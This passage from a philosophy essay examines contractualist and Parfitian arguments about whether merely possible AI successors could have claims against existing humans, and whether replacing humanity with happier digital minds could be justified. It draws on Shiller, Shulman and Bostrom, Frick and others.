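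However, the Wide Principle ranks outcomes, while Scanlon's theory is about wrongness. Parfit discussed this gap as the "No Complainants Claim", the view that an act cannot be wrong unless it wrongs someone who exists at some time. He granted that the claim has moral force, but answered that people whom we cause to have good lives would have reason to be grateful, and that giving people reasons for gratitude also matters, even if less than not giving them reasons for regret. He promised to return to the claim but never did, and in his 2016 talk he had denied that people who never exist could reasonably reject anything. So his last paper supports existential benefits, but it is not clear that he believed in existential claims.

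### Failing to benefit as a ground for rejection

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, develop the argument on his behalf and direct it at contractualists. They agree with Finneron-Burns that a being who never exists bears no burden. But they think avoiding burdens is at most half of what people have an interest in, because people also have an interest in receiving benefits. A principle that keeps a benefit from someone could then be open to rejection, just like one that burdens someone.

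Contractualists have rarely had to choose between burdens and missed benefits as grounds for objecting to a rule. Suppose one rule would leave me at level 60 and another would leave me at 80. We can call the difference a burden or a missed benefit without changing my objection. The distinction matters only when the choice affects who exists. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that the cases Scanlon usually discusses can't show that burdens alone matter.

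Defenders of this view can also say whose interests we would be ignoring. They argue that if the being existed, lived well and was glad to be alive, that life would provide the reason to reject a principle that forbids creating it. They do not claim that anyone's interests suffer in the world where the being is absent.

Being glad of one principle does not obviously give someone an objection to another. If everyone follows a principle that permits building the happy system at level 90, the system may exist and be glad that people accepted the principle. Someone who exists either way can easily move from "I would be glad of the alternative" to "I object to this", because they would live under either principle. Beard and Kaczmarek need the same inference to hold for a being who would exist under only one of them. Finneron-Burns denies that it does. They accuse her of begging the question, but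 they have not given her an independent reason to accept the inference.

They are more successful against Finneron-Burns's other argument, that existence is a precondition of having interests and not an interest itself. They reply that nobody needs to claim an interest in bare existence, because what matters is the kind of life a being would have. Nobody has an interest in living a life at level zero or in avoiding one. And if a being in agony can complain about a burden that it has only because someone created it, we can't dismiss a benefit merely because it depends on creation. Finneron-Burns can still say that the being in agony exists to make its complaint, while a happy being who was never created does not. But then she is relying on her argument about burdens, and the point about interests adds little.

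Beard and Kaczmarek also respond to Johann Frick, another contractualist, who defends the intuition that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Frick supports it partly by pointing out that nobody seems to have a duty to create a child just because the child would be happy. Beard and Kaczmarek suspect that people believe this partly out of concern for prospective parents' interest in deciding for themselves whether to have children. If they are right, the belief is weaker evidence about AI, because a company that declines to build a system isn't protecting its body or family life and can't appeal to the same interest. This weakens one reason for doubting that developers could owe something to systems they never build, though it does not show that they do.

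They don't think their arguments could force an unwilling contractualist to accept existential claims, and they regard denying such claims as one legitimate position among many.

### Whether never existing can be worse for someone

A bolder position gives non-existence the same value as a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. On this view, a being who never exists is worse off than it would have been with a good life, and so bears a burden in the ordinary sense. Beard and Kaczmarek would then not need to appeal to missed benefits. They attribute the position to Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve (2015) and to Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz (2015).

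This view is easy to confuse with a weaker claim. Otsuka (2017), in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, cites an earlier paper by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz for the claim that someone who exists is better off than if she had never existed. A woman might accept that about herself without thinking that things would have been worse for her if she had never existed. Only the stronger view gives a complaint to a being who never exists.

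Ingmar Persson defends the bolder position. He argues that nothing is intrinsically good or bad for a being who has never existed, and that it is worse for a being if nothing is good or bad for it than if things are good for it overall. He concludes that never existing is worse for a possible being than having a good life.

In *Persson's merely possible persons*, Krister Bykvist and Tim Campbell object that Persson's second premise compares two facts that can't both hold, since if nothing is good for a being, things are not good for it overall. They repair the argument by having it compare states of affairs, such as existing and not existing, but think it still fails because it treats having no value as having a value of zero. The number seven, unlike an object at zero degrees, has no temperature, so it is not colder than a cup of tea. Similarly, non-existence can be worse for a being than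 a good life only if non-existence has some value for that being, and Persson has not shown that it does.

Bykvist and Campbell also ask who the merely possible being is supposed to be. They imagine Tommy, a child who lived an utterly miserable life. Persson seems committed to saying that Tommy would have been better off never existing, because things would then have been neutral for a merely possible being. If that being is Tommy himself, then the same individual could be either a flesh-and-blood child or something with no body, location or power to cause anything, which is hard to believe. If it is someone else, we can't infer from its neutral state how things would have been for Tommy.

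Persson's remaining argument is an analogy with infants born without the capacity for consciousness. He says that nothing is good or bad for them, yet a good conscious life would be better for them than the life they have. Bykvist and Campbell answer that such an infant is at least a living animal, and so a much better candidate for having a welfare level of zero than something that doesn't exist. In the AI case, a trained system that nobody has ever run might be like the infant, if it could become conscious. A design that nobody has trained is more like the merely possible being.

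These criticisms damage Persson's argument more than Parfit's, because Parfit never assigns non-existence a value. But without such a value, it is hard for him to say what an uncreated being has lost.

### Hare on people who are never actual

The MIT philosopher Caspar Hare argues against moral actualism, the theory that only the interests of actual people affect whether an act is right. According to a summary of his *Voices from another world* (2007), one of his objections is that if actualism were true, an act that no one performs could have a different moral status from the one it would have if someone performed it.

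The miserable system at level −50 shows how this can happen. If the company doesn't build it, the system never becomes actual, so an actualist ignores the suffering it would have had, and building it would apparently have been fine. If the company does build it, the system is actual and building it was wrong. The company therefore can't learn from the theory whether it may build the system until it has decided whether to.

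Scanlon's phrase about those who "actually exist" invites this objection if we read it literally. Contractualists can avoid it by asking, for each principle, who would exist if everyone followed it, as Finneron-Burns's argument about burdens does. In *What is Moral Actualism*, Bax defends a similar version of actualism against Hare. It judges each action by its effects on the people who would exist if someone performed it. Views that count only actual people may still face other problems. In an abstract, Gustafsson (2024) reports a case in which a utilitarian version of such a view recommends choices that are worse for everyone whose interests it counts.

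Hare's own proposal is to give weight to roles by sometimes comparing how you fare with how someone else would have fared in your place, even if that other person never exists. This resembles Kumar's account of standpoints, and Parfit's warning about "general persons" applies to it too. But it explains why the hasty developer should have waited, since the occupant of the role "the company's next system" would then have been at 80 instead of 40.

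The proposal alone does not imply that anyone must fill the role. A company that builds nothing, for example, has no next system to treat badly. An advocate of replacement could make a stronger case by choosing a broader role, such as "the inhabitants of Earth in 2250". If those inhabitants would live at level 60 as humans and level 100 as AI beings, replacement improves the position of whoever holds the role. If we instead describe the role as "humanity's descendants in 2250", replacement leaves it empty and the improvement disappears. The advocate therefore has to explain why the broader description is the right one, and why people alive now may choose who fills the role.

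### If every uncreated being can complain

Finneron-Burns's paralysis objection is that almost every act prevents someone from existing, so if uncreated beings could complain, almost every act would be wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek agree that this is a serious problem for the bolder view that each uncreated being suffers the same harm as a person forced to live a neutral life.

But an objection alone does not make a principle reasonable to reject, because someone else may object just as strongly to the alternative. Suppose P will exist only if I take a walk, and Q only if I stay at home. P can object to a principle that requires me to stay at home, and Q can object to one that requires me to walk. I know nothing that favours either of them. Their objections are equally strong, so neither can reasonably reject a principle that lets me do as I like.

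Beard and Kaczmarek make a related point about an example from the philosopher John Broome. Planners count the lives that a safer road will save but ignore the far greater well-being of the survivors' descendants. Frick takes this as evidence that we think extra happy lives have no value. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that planners ignore the descendants because they know so little about them. They point out that we do count effects on future lives when the whole purpose of a measure, such as genetic screening, is to improve those lives.

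Equal ignorance therefore prevents paralysis, but it doesn't help when we can predict who will benefit. A couple who don't want children may still know that any child of theirs would probably have a good life. A principle requiring them to have one would burden them for perhaps twenty years, while a principle letting them refuse would deprive the child, if it had a claim, of an entire life. If the child's claim counted at full strength, it would usually outweigh theirs, and a great many childless people would have acted wrongly. Replacement raises the same problem, because its advocates can foresee successors with good lives, each of which might contain more good than any living human has left to lose.

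### Whether comparative claims come first

Beard and Kaczmarek respond to this problem by ranking claims. They say it is "entirely open to us" to hold that existing people's smaller benefits outweigh the huge benefits we could give to merely possible people. The two kinds of benefit lead to different kinds of claim, comparative and existential, and comparative claims could take "(a greater or lesser) degree of priority" over existential ones.

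This would rescue the couple, and it would rescue most humans from their successors, but Beard and Kaczmarek do not argue for it. A difference in kind doesn't tell us which claim is weaker. A drowning person and someone I owe money to have different kinds of claim on me, and we need a further reason to say that the drowning person comes first. Beard and Kaczmarek also can't easily say that withholding a benefit is less serious than imposing a burden, because their reply to Finneron-Burns depends on treating the two as equally good grounds for rejection.

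Parfit considered a similar ranking, which he called the Two-Tier View, and rejected it as an account of which outcomes are better. He imagined three outcomes in which Tom, Dick and Harry live to different ages or never exist:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 |

Moving from A to B gives Tom, who exists in both, twenty more years of life. It also replaces Dick's eighty years with Harry's sixty, a loss of twenty years of existential benefit. If comparative benefits like Tom's weigh even slightly more than existential ones, B is better than A. For the same reason, C is better than B because Harry gains twenty years, and A is better than C because Dick does. Each outcome is then better than one of the others and worse than the other. Parfit found it more plausible that all three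 are equally good, as the Wide Principle implies.

He was more sympathetic to the ranking as a view about how to act. In another case, Jack is 70 and about to die. We can either give him one more year or make the next person to exist Jane, who will live to 80, instead of Sally, who will live to 60. Parfit thought the second option has the better outcome, but that we might still believe we ought to save Jack. He compared this to saving our own children instead of a larger number of strangers. He also warned that if each generation put itself first, the generations together might "wreck the Earth".

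Contractualism can adopt this version without claiming that one outcome is better than another, because it is about how we may act. Parfit called such beliefs "fairly plausible", which is some support. But the comparison with our own children suggests that existing people have priority because of our relationship to them, not because existential claims are weak in themselves. That relationship could be enough to give existing people priority in the case of replacement, since we have ties to them and cannot yet have any to a particular successor.

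Otsuka offers a fuller argument. Suppose we can either help Beth live to 70, or let her die at 50 and create Ann, who would live to 71. Creating Ann would produce 121 years of life instead of 70, yet Otsuka thinks we should help Beth. Beth will exist whatever we do, so if we don't help her, we will certainly have made someone worse off. If we help her, Ann never exists, and a merely possible person is "no one and nothing", with no standing to complain.

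But when every way of meeting Beth's complaint would leave someone else with a complaint about as strong, he thinks we should choose the outcome with the best pattern of lives, whoever lives them. This would let him treat a choice among all three of Parfit's outcomes as a tie.

Otsuka argues for Beth's priority, but Beard and Kaczmarek can't use his argument as it stands, because it gives Ann no claim at all and they want her to have a claim that ranks below Beth's. The most natural reason to rank Ann's claim lower is that nobody has to live with the loss if we ignore it. If that is a good reason, though, it seems to show that her claim has no weight, not just that it has less. If it is a bad reason, we need some other ground for putting Beth first. Beard and Kaczmarek therefore seem to have stipulated the priority, and a defender of existential claims still needs to show why these claims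 have less weight rather than none.

### What changes when claimants can be copied

An AI being's complaint would have to be roughly that its life would have been good for it, and that existing people could have given it that life but refused in order to keep something for themselves. Unless Persson is right, it could not add that the refusal made it worse off, whereas a human can object that being killed or dispossessed would make them worse off.

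It is also harder to say who is complaining when the being is a copy. With humans, a particular egg and sperm at least pick out one possible child. But if a company could run any number of identical copies of a trained model, nothing distinguishes the thousandth copy it didn't run from the thousand-and-first. If the claim belongs to the type, running one copy would satisfy it and the number wouldn't matter. If every possible copy has its own claim, the company could never satisfy them all, because after running a million copies it would face the same complaint from the next one.

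Giving priority to comparative claims would protect existing AI beings, as well as humans, from unlimited numbers of newcomers. Extra copies need computing power, and once they slow down or crowd out the copies already running, those copies can object that they are worse off than they would otherwise be.

In Scanlon's theory, numbers can break ties between equally serious complaints, and companies would have unusual control over the numbers. The size of a human population depends on millions of separate decisions about having children, while one company could decide how many copies of an AI to run. If existential claims were as serious as the claim not to be killed, a company could break the tie in the AIs' favor simply by planning a larger deployment.

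If we are ranking outcomes, as Parfit was, the number of copies matters directly. He divided his Wide Principle into two parts to avoid the conclusion that had put him off it in 1984, which was that vast numbers of barely worthwhile lives could be better than fewer excellent ones. In his Wide Dual Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. We can adapt his example to machines. Suppose that the same hardware could support either a million AI beings at level 1,000 or 100 billion at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times the total benefit, but each life in the smaller one is a thousand times better. Parfit judged the smaller population better.

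Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, argues that even the best version of this principle cannot avoid the conclusion Parfit wanted to escape. One reading he considers compares ratios. Suppose that a gain in the total outweighs a loss for each individual when the ratio between the totals is at least ten times the ratio between the individual levels. If the smaller population has a total of one billion with each life at level 1,000, a larger population with each life at level 1 is better once it reaches 10 trillion lives. A human population of that size is hard to imagine, but the size of an AI population depends on hardware. An advocate of replacement who relies on Parfit's principle may therefore have to recommend a very large number of successors who are barely glad to exist.

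One way to avoid having to say who has the complaint is to appeal to a loss to the world as a whole. *Against Person Affecting Views* (2009) proposes that this is what we regret when a good life is missed. It argues that we can't regret the missed life for the sake of someone who never existed, because there are no souls waiting to be born. But Scanlon allows only personal reasons for rejecting a principle, so a loss to the world gives nobody grounds to reject one. An advocate of replacement who accepts the proposal therefore has to explain how such a loss could count at all.

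## The view that successors' value can count without any complaint

Advocates of replacement could argue that a world of AI successors would be better than a human one, and that we have moral reason to bring about the better world even if nobody could complain when we don't. This argument avoids the difficulties about merely possible beings. But it bases part of morality on something other than what we can justify to each person, and contractualists would have to decide whether to allow that.

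### Shiller's argument for replacing ourselves

The most direct argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
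3. So we will be able to create beings whose lives are much better than ours and who use resources more efficiently.
4. We should make the lives of later generations much better whenever the cost to us would be comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Gradually replacing ourselves would cost us comparatively little.
6. So we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to artificial successors.

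Shiller takes the first two steps for granted, though he admits that machine consciousness is controversial. He spends more effort on the fourth, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from a more widely accepted principle, which forbids us to improve our own lives when future generations would lose far more than we gain. For example, we should not keep heating the planet for profit, even though the people who suffer most will owe their existence to our decision.

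He then argues that we can't accept the ban on making the future worse without also accepting a duty to make it better. Where the non-identity problem arises, we can't lower any particular future person's well-being. A rule against lowering well-being must then forbid choosing the lower of two levels, which is the same as requiring the higher. He adds that most policies will have both good and bad effects in the far future, so if only the bad effects counted, we could hardly ever act.

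Shiller deliberately doesn't say what explains our obligations to future people, and a contractualist can use this to resist him. Suppose a reckless energy policy would leave people in 2150 with polluted air and lives at level 15, while a cleaner policy would lead to different people living at level 60. Suppose too that future humans would live at level 60 and AI successors at 100. The gaps are 45 and 40, so Shiller would treat the two choices similarly. But the people at level 15 can object to the policy that made them sick, as Finneron-Burns argues, while the healthy humans at level 60 have nothing similar to object to. A contractualist can therefore condemn the energy policy and still deny that we have to let AI replace us.

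This reply is weaker when nobody lives badly. Many people think the hasty developer should have waited for the system at level 80. If they are right, and neither system has a complaint, then the prospect of a better life for someone else can give us the kind of reason Shiller needs, one that doesn't depend on anyone having a complaint.

Even then, it isn't clear what a "comparatively low cost" is. If it only has to be low relative to the benefits, almost any sacrifice qualifies once the future is long enough, and Shiller does stress that the advantages of a lasting utopia would keep accruing. If it has to be low in itself, we can't assume that ending human reproduction would qualify, because many people regard having children as one of the most important things in their lives. Shiller seems to have both meanings in mind, since he also says that the extinction would have to happen in relative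 comfort and suggests that the last humans need not be lonely, because their artificial progeny would keep them company.

His conclusion is milder than the word "extinction" suggests. He rules out force and suicide and imagines that each generation might be smaller than the one before. He wouldn't bar anyone from having children. He also leaves open whether we have any obligation to replace ourselves, saying only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do". In practice this is close to voluntary succession, and it gives no support to replacement by killing or imposed childlessness.

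Shiller also considers whether anything valuable about humans would be lost. Some people think our imperfections make our lives deeper. He answers that designers could give successors whichever imperfections improve a life, and that it would be surprising if humans happened to have exactly the right ones. Medicine might remove our defects instead, but he expects building new beings to be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for repair. Others value human beings for the sake of diversity, and he replies that artificial beings could differ from each other far more than humans do. He allows that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities, which is odd because he is arguing for extinction.

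### How much more good successors could do with the same resources

Shiller's third step depends on how efficiently successors could turn resources into well-being. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could do this vastly more efficiently than humans, and they call a being that does so a super-beneficiary. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from any sacrifice that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

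Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Several depend on what well-being is. If it consists of pleasure, engineers could remove boredom, or create pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think that such pleasures are possible. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its chances to reproduce, but no single meal can gain it nearly as much, so natural selection favored intense pain more than intense pleasure. Engineers could design minds without this bias. If well-being consists of satisfied desires, a digital mind could be made to want something trivial, such as for there to be at least fourteen stars.

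Digital minds would have other advantages on almost any theory of well-being, because they would be quick to copy and need few resources to run. In one of their illustrations, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life, before counting any difference in how good the lives are.

Running a mind twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware, at least up to a point, so speed doesn't create much more subjective life per unit of hardware. But it lets one individual live through thousands of years of experience in a single calendar year. This matters to contractualists because an AI being that already exists would then have a comparative claim to more hardware. If we refused, it would have a much shorter life, as measured by its own experience. Once super-beneficiaries exist, they have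 complaints of their own, so their claims don't have to rest on impersonal value. Shulman and Bostrom report that the philosopher Nicholas Agar treats this as a reason not to create such beings, since we might then owe them resources that humans need.

Shulman and Bostrom say that, from a simple utilitarian point of view, we ought to give existing super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. They don't recommend this. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian who cares only about total well-being, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the best one. From an ordinary human perspective, it might also be at least 90% as good as the best one, because digital minds could produce so much wealth that even a tiny share would leave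 humans very rich.

Their argument therefore supports giving digital minds most of the world's resources much more than it supports human extinction. A strict utilitarian could still object to leaving humans the last 0.01%. If all the available resources could support 10 trillion AI beings, that share could support a billion. But the utilitarian would have to believe that maximising the total outweighs the survival of humanity. Anyone unsure about that has good reason to accept the split.

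The split would also have to last, even though humans would be vastly outnumbered. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who are motivated to uphold the split. They acknowledge that engineering someone's preferences to secure their consent may be objectionable, and ask what we would think of doing the same to human children.

### Successors as a fallback

Shiller compares artificial successors with a human future that we could have instead, while Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, compare them with no human future. They think humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and we should try to prevent extinction. But if climate change became irreversible, or incurable viruses kept spreading, they think we should create successors to preserve part of that value. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that if nothing of value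 exists elsewhere in the universe, the end of life on Earth might be the end of all value.

Lavazza and Vilaça imagine humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people, including their voices, knowledge, affections and tastes. They took the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother asks a robot to study her sick daughter so that it can take the girl's place if she dies. In a reply to another critic, Walter Glannon, they explain that they mean training an AI system to have the dispositions typical of human beings, not uploading anyone's mind.

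Lavazza and Vilaça think these robot successors would be worth creating even if they weren't conscious. The robots could still behave morally towards each other, and might be able to restart life or speed up its evolution until sentient beings appeared again. Lavazza and Vilaça conclude that the robots' value would fall somewhere between instrumental and intrinsic.

One of Erler's (2024) two main worries in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* is that the effort spent creating AI successors might be better spent on preventing human extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors could resist a destructive superintelligence, but Erler points out that we could presumably use such a network to save humans too.

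The other worry is whether successors would have value if they weren't conscious. Erler asks how many of us would choose extra years as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything we did, even if we became brilliant at chess or wrote a great novel that nobody would consciously read. He thinks few would, and he doubts the value of a world of unconscious successors for the same reason. He recommends reading the proposal as a case for creating conscious AI.

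In their response, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) agree that prevention comes first but say we can also create successors as an insurance policy. They partly concede the point about consciousness, describing successors whose value would be "oriented towards" preserving the human heritage and creating life that could become conscious. They also suggest building hybrids that combine computers with lab-grown brain tissue. This does not answer Erler's sleepwalker objection, because a world that might one day contain conscious beings again has its value mainly because of those beings.

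Contractualists need not oppose such a fallback. If no humans could survive anyway, creating successors wouldn't deprive anyone of a future. People alive before the catastrophe might object if the project took money away from prevention, but otherwise nobody would have much of a complaint. Impersonal value could then be a good enough reason to create the successors.

### Why Scanlon leaves impersonal value out of the test

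Scanlon accepts that impersonal value gives us reasons to act. He says, for instance, that we have reason to relieve the pain of animals and that "failing to respond to this reason is a moral fault". But he argued in 1998 that such reasons can't be grounds for rejecting a principle. His test concerns only what we owe to each other, so grounds for rejection correspond to kinds of concern that we owe to individuals, and impersonal reasons by definition aren't kinds of concern for any individual.

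On Scanlon's view, the good that successors would bring into the world might give us reasons to act, but it doesn't help settle what we owe to the people they would replace. Similarly, a judge deciding whether a builder owes a customer a refund may believe that the money would do more good at a hospital, and whoever wins might even have a strong reason to donate it. But neither point helps settle whether the builder owes the refund.

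So contractualists can accept much of what Shiller says about value. They can use impersonal value to choose among options that wrong nobody. For example, if a company could build either of two AI systems, and nobody had a serious objection to either, the company would have a reason to build the one that would have the better life.

### Parfit's proposal to admit impersonal reasons

Parfit thought that Scanlon's explanation depended on a mistake about what Scanlon's theory does. In 1998 Scanlon had presented the theory as an account of what it is for an act to be wrong. If "wrong" just means "forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject", Scanlon can stipulate which reasons are relevant, but then his formula is true by definition and a utilitarian need not deny it.

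Parfit thought Scanlon should make the more ambitious claim that when reasonable principles forbid an act, this makes the act wrong in further senses: we can't justify it to others, we deserve blame for it, and it gives us reason for remorse and others reason for indignation. Scanlon had already conceded in 2004 that he should not have described contractualism as an account of the property of wrongness. Parfit argued that after this concession Scanlon could no longer exclude impersonal reasons by definition, because how badly an act makes things go might well affect whether we deserve blame for it.

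Parfit described two ways for Scanlon to respond. Scanlon could still exclude appeals to the goodness or badness of outcomes as grounds for rejecting a principle, but admit that an act his test condemns might sometimes be justified because it prevents things from going much worse. Or he could allow those appeals, which Parfit preferred. Existing people could then object to the selfish energy policy because it makes things go much worse, even though it is worse for nobody. Parfit gave this objection to existing people because people who never exist can't object.

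The option Parfit liked less is arguably more dangerous for humans. It would let a good enough outcome justify wronging people, without anyone having to show that their objections were unreasonable. In his preferred version, the value of the outcome must at least be weighed against those objections.

Scanlon's 2004 remarks begin to answer this argument. He said that he could drop his claim about the property of wrongness without affecting his other claims for contractualism, which suggests that he didn't rely on it to exclude impersonal reasons. His defenders could add that, in one of Parfit's own senses, an act is "wrong" when we can't justify it *to others*, which raises the question of who those others are and what the act does to them. Parfit's argument is more persuasive about blame and remorse. Someone who destroyed the last copy of a great poem might deserve blame even if nobody had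 any claim to read it.

### What the amended theory would say about replacement

Parfit denied that his change would turn Scanlon's theory into a form of consequentialism. He thought I could still reject a principle that permits imposing a great burden on me to give many others small benefits, even if the outcome would be better. So he would probably have said that people could also reject a principle that permits killing and replacing them. But his example concerns small benefits, while each AI successor would get a whole life, and he doesn't explain how to weigh a better outcome against a personal complaint.

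Suppose that each human generation would contain 10 billion people at a well-being level of 60, and each generation of successors 10 billion AI beings at a level of 100. The successors would add 400 billion more units of well-being per generation than humans would. If the amended theory weighed complaints against that total, enough generations could outweigh anyone's death, and the theory would permit the sort of sacrifice that Scanlon wanted to rule out.

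The theory could instead let impersonal value decide only when nobody has a serious personal complaint. The hasty developer should then wait six months if the delay burdens other people only slightly. But nobody may kill or sterilise people to make room for successors, however good the successors' lives would be. This version seems better to me because it handles Parfit's energy policy without justifying leaving Jones in pain in the transmitter room. However, it gives advocates of replacement very little support, since impersonal value stops counting as soon as living people would lose something important.

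Parfit also wanted Scanlon to let people object on behalf of groups. Suppose Jack and a million other people will die at 30 unless we help. We can either help only Jack, who would then live to 70, or help everyone, including Jack, live to 35. Scanlon's view seems to favour Jack, because his 40 extra years are worth much more than anyone else's five. Parfit found this clearly false and concluded that the others may appeal to their combined benefit.

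This change would strengthen the position of AI beings who already exist in large numbers, but not of those who never exist. Parfit also gave people stronger claims the worse off they are. If humans have a welfare level of 60 and AI beings 100, the same benefit would matter more if it went to a human. Together, his changes don't clearly favour successors, and they would let a critic of replacement appeal to impersonal value too.

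### Why extinction seems bad

Many philosophers think that human extinction would be a terrible outcome, and some of their explanations also favour replacement. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025, conference draft) examines the explanation of Jeff McMahan, who considers extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes. In a case McMahan takes from Jonathan Glover, a pill makes everyone alive as well off as possible but also infertile. Roberts represents the case with the numbers in the first two rows below. The third row adds AI successors.

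| Outcome | Existing people | Later beings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many people refuse the pill | 8 | Many humans at 10 |
| Everyone takes the pill | 10 | None |
| Everyone takes the pill and AI successors follow | 10 | Many AI beings at 12 |

McMahan thinks it would be worse if everyone took the pill, even though each existing person would be better off. As Roberts reads him, this must be because of the people who would have had good lives. He thinks they matter for their own sakes and not just because they would add to the total. So his conclusion about which outcome is better doesn't rely only on impersonal value.

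Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter, and even that never existing deprives them of something. But she thinks McMahan needs a further premise, that the loss of never existing counts as much as other losses. She suggests that a loss might count against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. This yields the asymmetry, because the miserable child exists in the outcome where it loses out, while the happy child who is never created does not. On this view, other things being equal, the end of humanity would make the world neither better nor worse. She doesn't claim to have proved this view, only that McMahan can't assume it is false.

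Her proposal resembles Finneron-Burns's argument that nobody bears the burden of non-existence, but it concerns which outcomes are better, while Finneron-Burns asks who can reject a principle. So philosophers who rank outcomes directly, without appealing to complaints, still have to argue about merely possible beings.

McMahan's explanation also gives no reason why the later beings should be human. If extinction is bad because people miss out on good lives, then successors with better lives could more than make up for it, and the third row would be the best of the three. To oppose replacement on impersonal grounds, we need some value that AI successors wouldn't supply.

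### Whether AI successors could carry humanity's value

Johann Frick, who also defends neutrality about adding people, offers such a value in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it into the future. This doesn't commit him to creating as many happy people as possible, just as someone who values the Welsh language wants people to go on speaking it but needn't want as many speakers as possible.

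It is less clear that Frick's argument rules out AI successors. He connects humanity's value with capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to create and appreciate art and science. AI beings might have all of these. If humanity is valuable because of what humans can do, it's hard to see why that value would disappear if successors could do the same things at least as well.

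Defenders of humanity could say that the value belongs to our species and its history, not just to capacities that others might share. Shiller considers the suggestion that we are irreplaceable because undirected nature produced us, and calls it ad hoc. That seems fair if naturalness is supposed to be a great virtue in its own right. But we often value particular things for their history. A museum that burned a Vermeer to make room for a better painting would improve its collection but still destroy something it had reason to keep. Similarly, we could have reason to preserve humanity even if successors would be more impressive. On this view, successors descended from human culture would carry some of the value, as a language carries on part of an older one, but they couldn't replace all of it.

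Lavazza and Vilaça rely on something like this continuity when they call for robots to inherit our memories and dispositions. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that artificial offspring could make existing people's lives more meaningful, partly by giving them a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that go on after they die. If he is right, people have a personal reason to want successors, and a contractualist can count it. But artificial offspring could provide this afterlife while humans survive too. And people who would find no comfort in being survived by machines could have a personal reason not to want such successors.

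Frick's argument may also rule out only full replacement. If what matters is that humanity continues, a few million humans might be enough, even if AI beings had nearly all the resources, as they would under Shulman and Bostrom's split.

### Giving priority to groups

Another way to defend humanity uses only facts about well-being. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, but this doesn't protect humans. Suppose each life's contribution to the goodness of the world is the square root of its well-being. A human at level 100 then contributes 10. If the same resources instead support ten AI beings at level 10,000, each contributes 100, for a total of 1,000.

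Group prioritarianism adds up the well-being within each group and then gives priority to the worse-off group. Suppose that 1% of the world's resources produces 1 unit of well-being if humans have it and 1,000 units if AI beings do, and that the value of the world is the sum of the square roots of the two groups' well-being. If the AI beings get everything, that value is about 316.2. If humans keep 0.1%, it is about 316.4. Replacement is therefore worse on this view, but only by about 0.05%. With 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the best share for humans would be about 0.01%, the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration. If we use logarithms instead of square roots, the best policy is to divide resources equally. The view doesn't specify how much priority the worse-off group should get, and the answer depends almost entirely on that.

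The answer also depends on what counts as a group. If humans and AI beings form one group, only the total matters and the AI beings should get everything. If each individual is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism. A defender could say that a group matters when belonging to it explains large differences in well-being, which would put humans and super-beneficiaries in separate groups.

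But then we have to avoid rewarding people for creating groups. A single group with 1,000 units has a value of about 31.6, while two groups with 500 each have a combined value of about 44.7. Without some restriction, we could improve the world by slightly oppressing half of a population, because that would split it into two groups. The obvious restriction is that we can't rank worlds containing different groups. With this restriction, we can explain why we shouldn't starve humans to feed AI beings who already live alongside us, but we can't say whether creating those beings made the world better or worse.

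Scanlon's theory wouldn't let humans cite humanity's share of the world's value as a complaint in any case, because nobody may object on behalf of a group. A woman who wants to reject a principle permitting replacement has to say what the principle would do to her.

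## The Kantian objection to using living people for the sake of successors

An existing person could object that replacing her would use her. If people alive now have to work, pay or make way so that better beings can follow, somebody seems to be treating their lives as raw material. Kant gave this objection its classic form. It applies to some kinds of replacement much better than others, and if we take "use" literally, it doesn't apply to the most violent kind at all.

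### Price and dignity

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant looked for a principle that binds all rational beings, whatever they want. He thought rational beings could support such a principle because their existence has worth in itself, whereas things like houses and promotions have worth only because somebody wants them. From this he drew the Formula of Humanity, which requires us to use humanity, in our own person and in everyone else's, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means" (4:429 in the standard German edition).

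Under the formula, people may use each other. A passenger uses a bus driver to get across town, the driver uses passengers to earn a living, and neither does anything wrong. The formula also requires more than avoiding mere use. Samuel Kerstein's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Treating Persons as Means*, explains that Kant thought we could fail to treat someone as an end without using her, for example by showing contempt for her.

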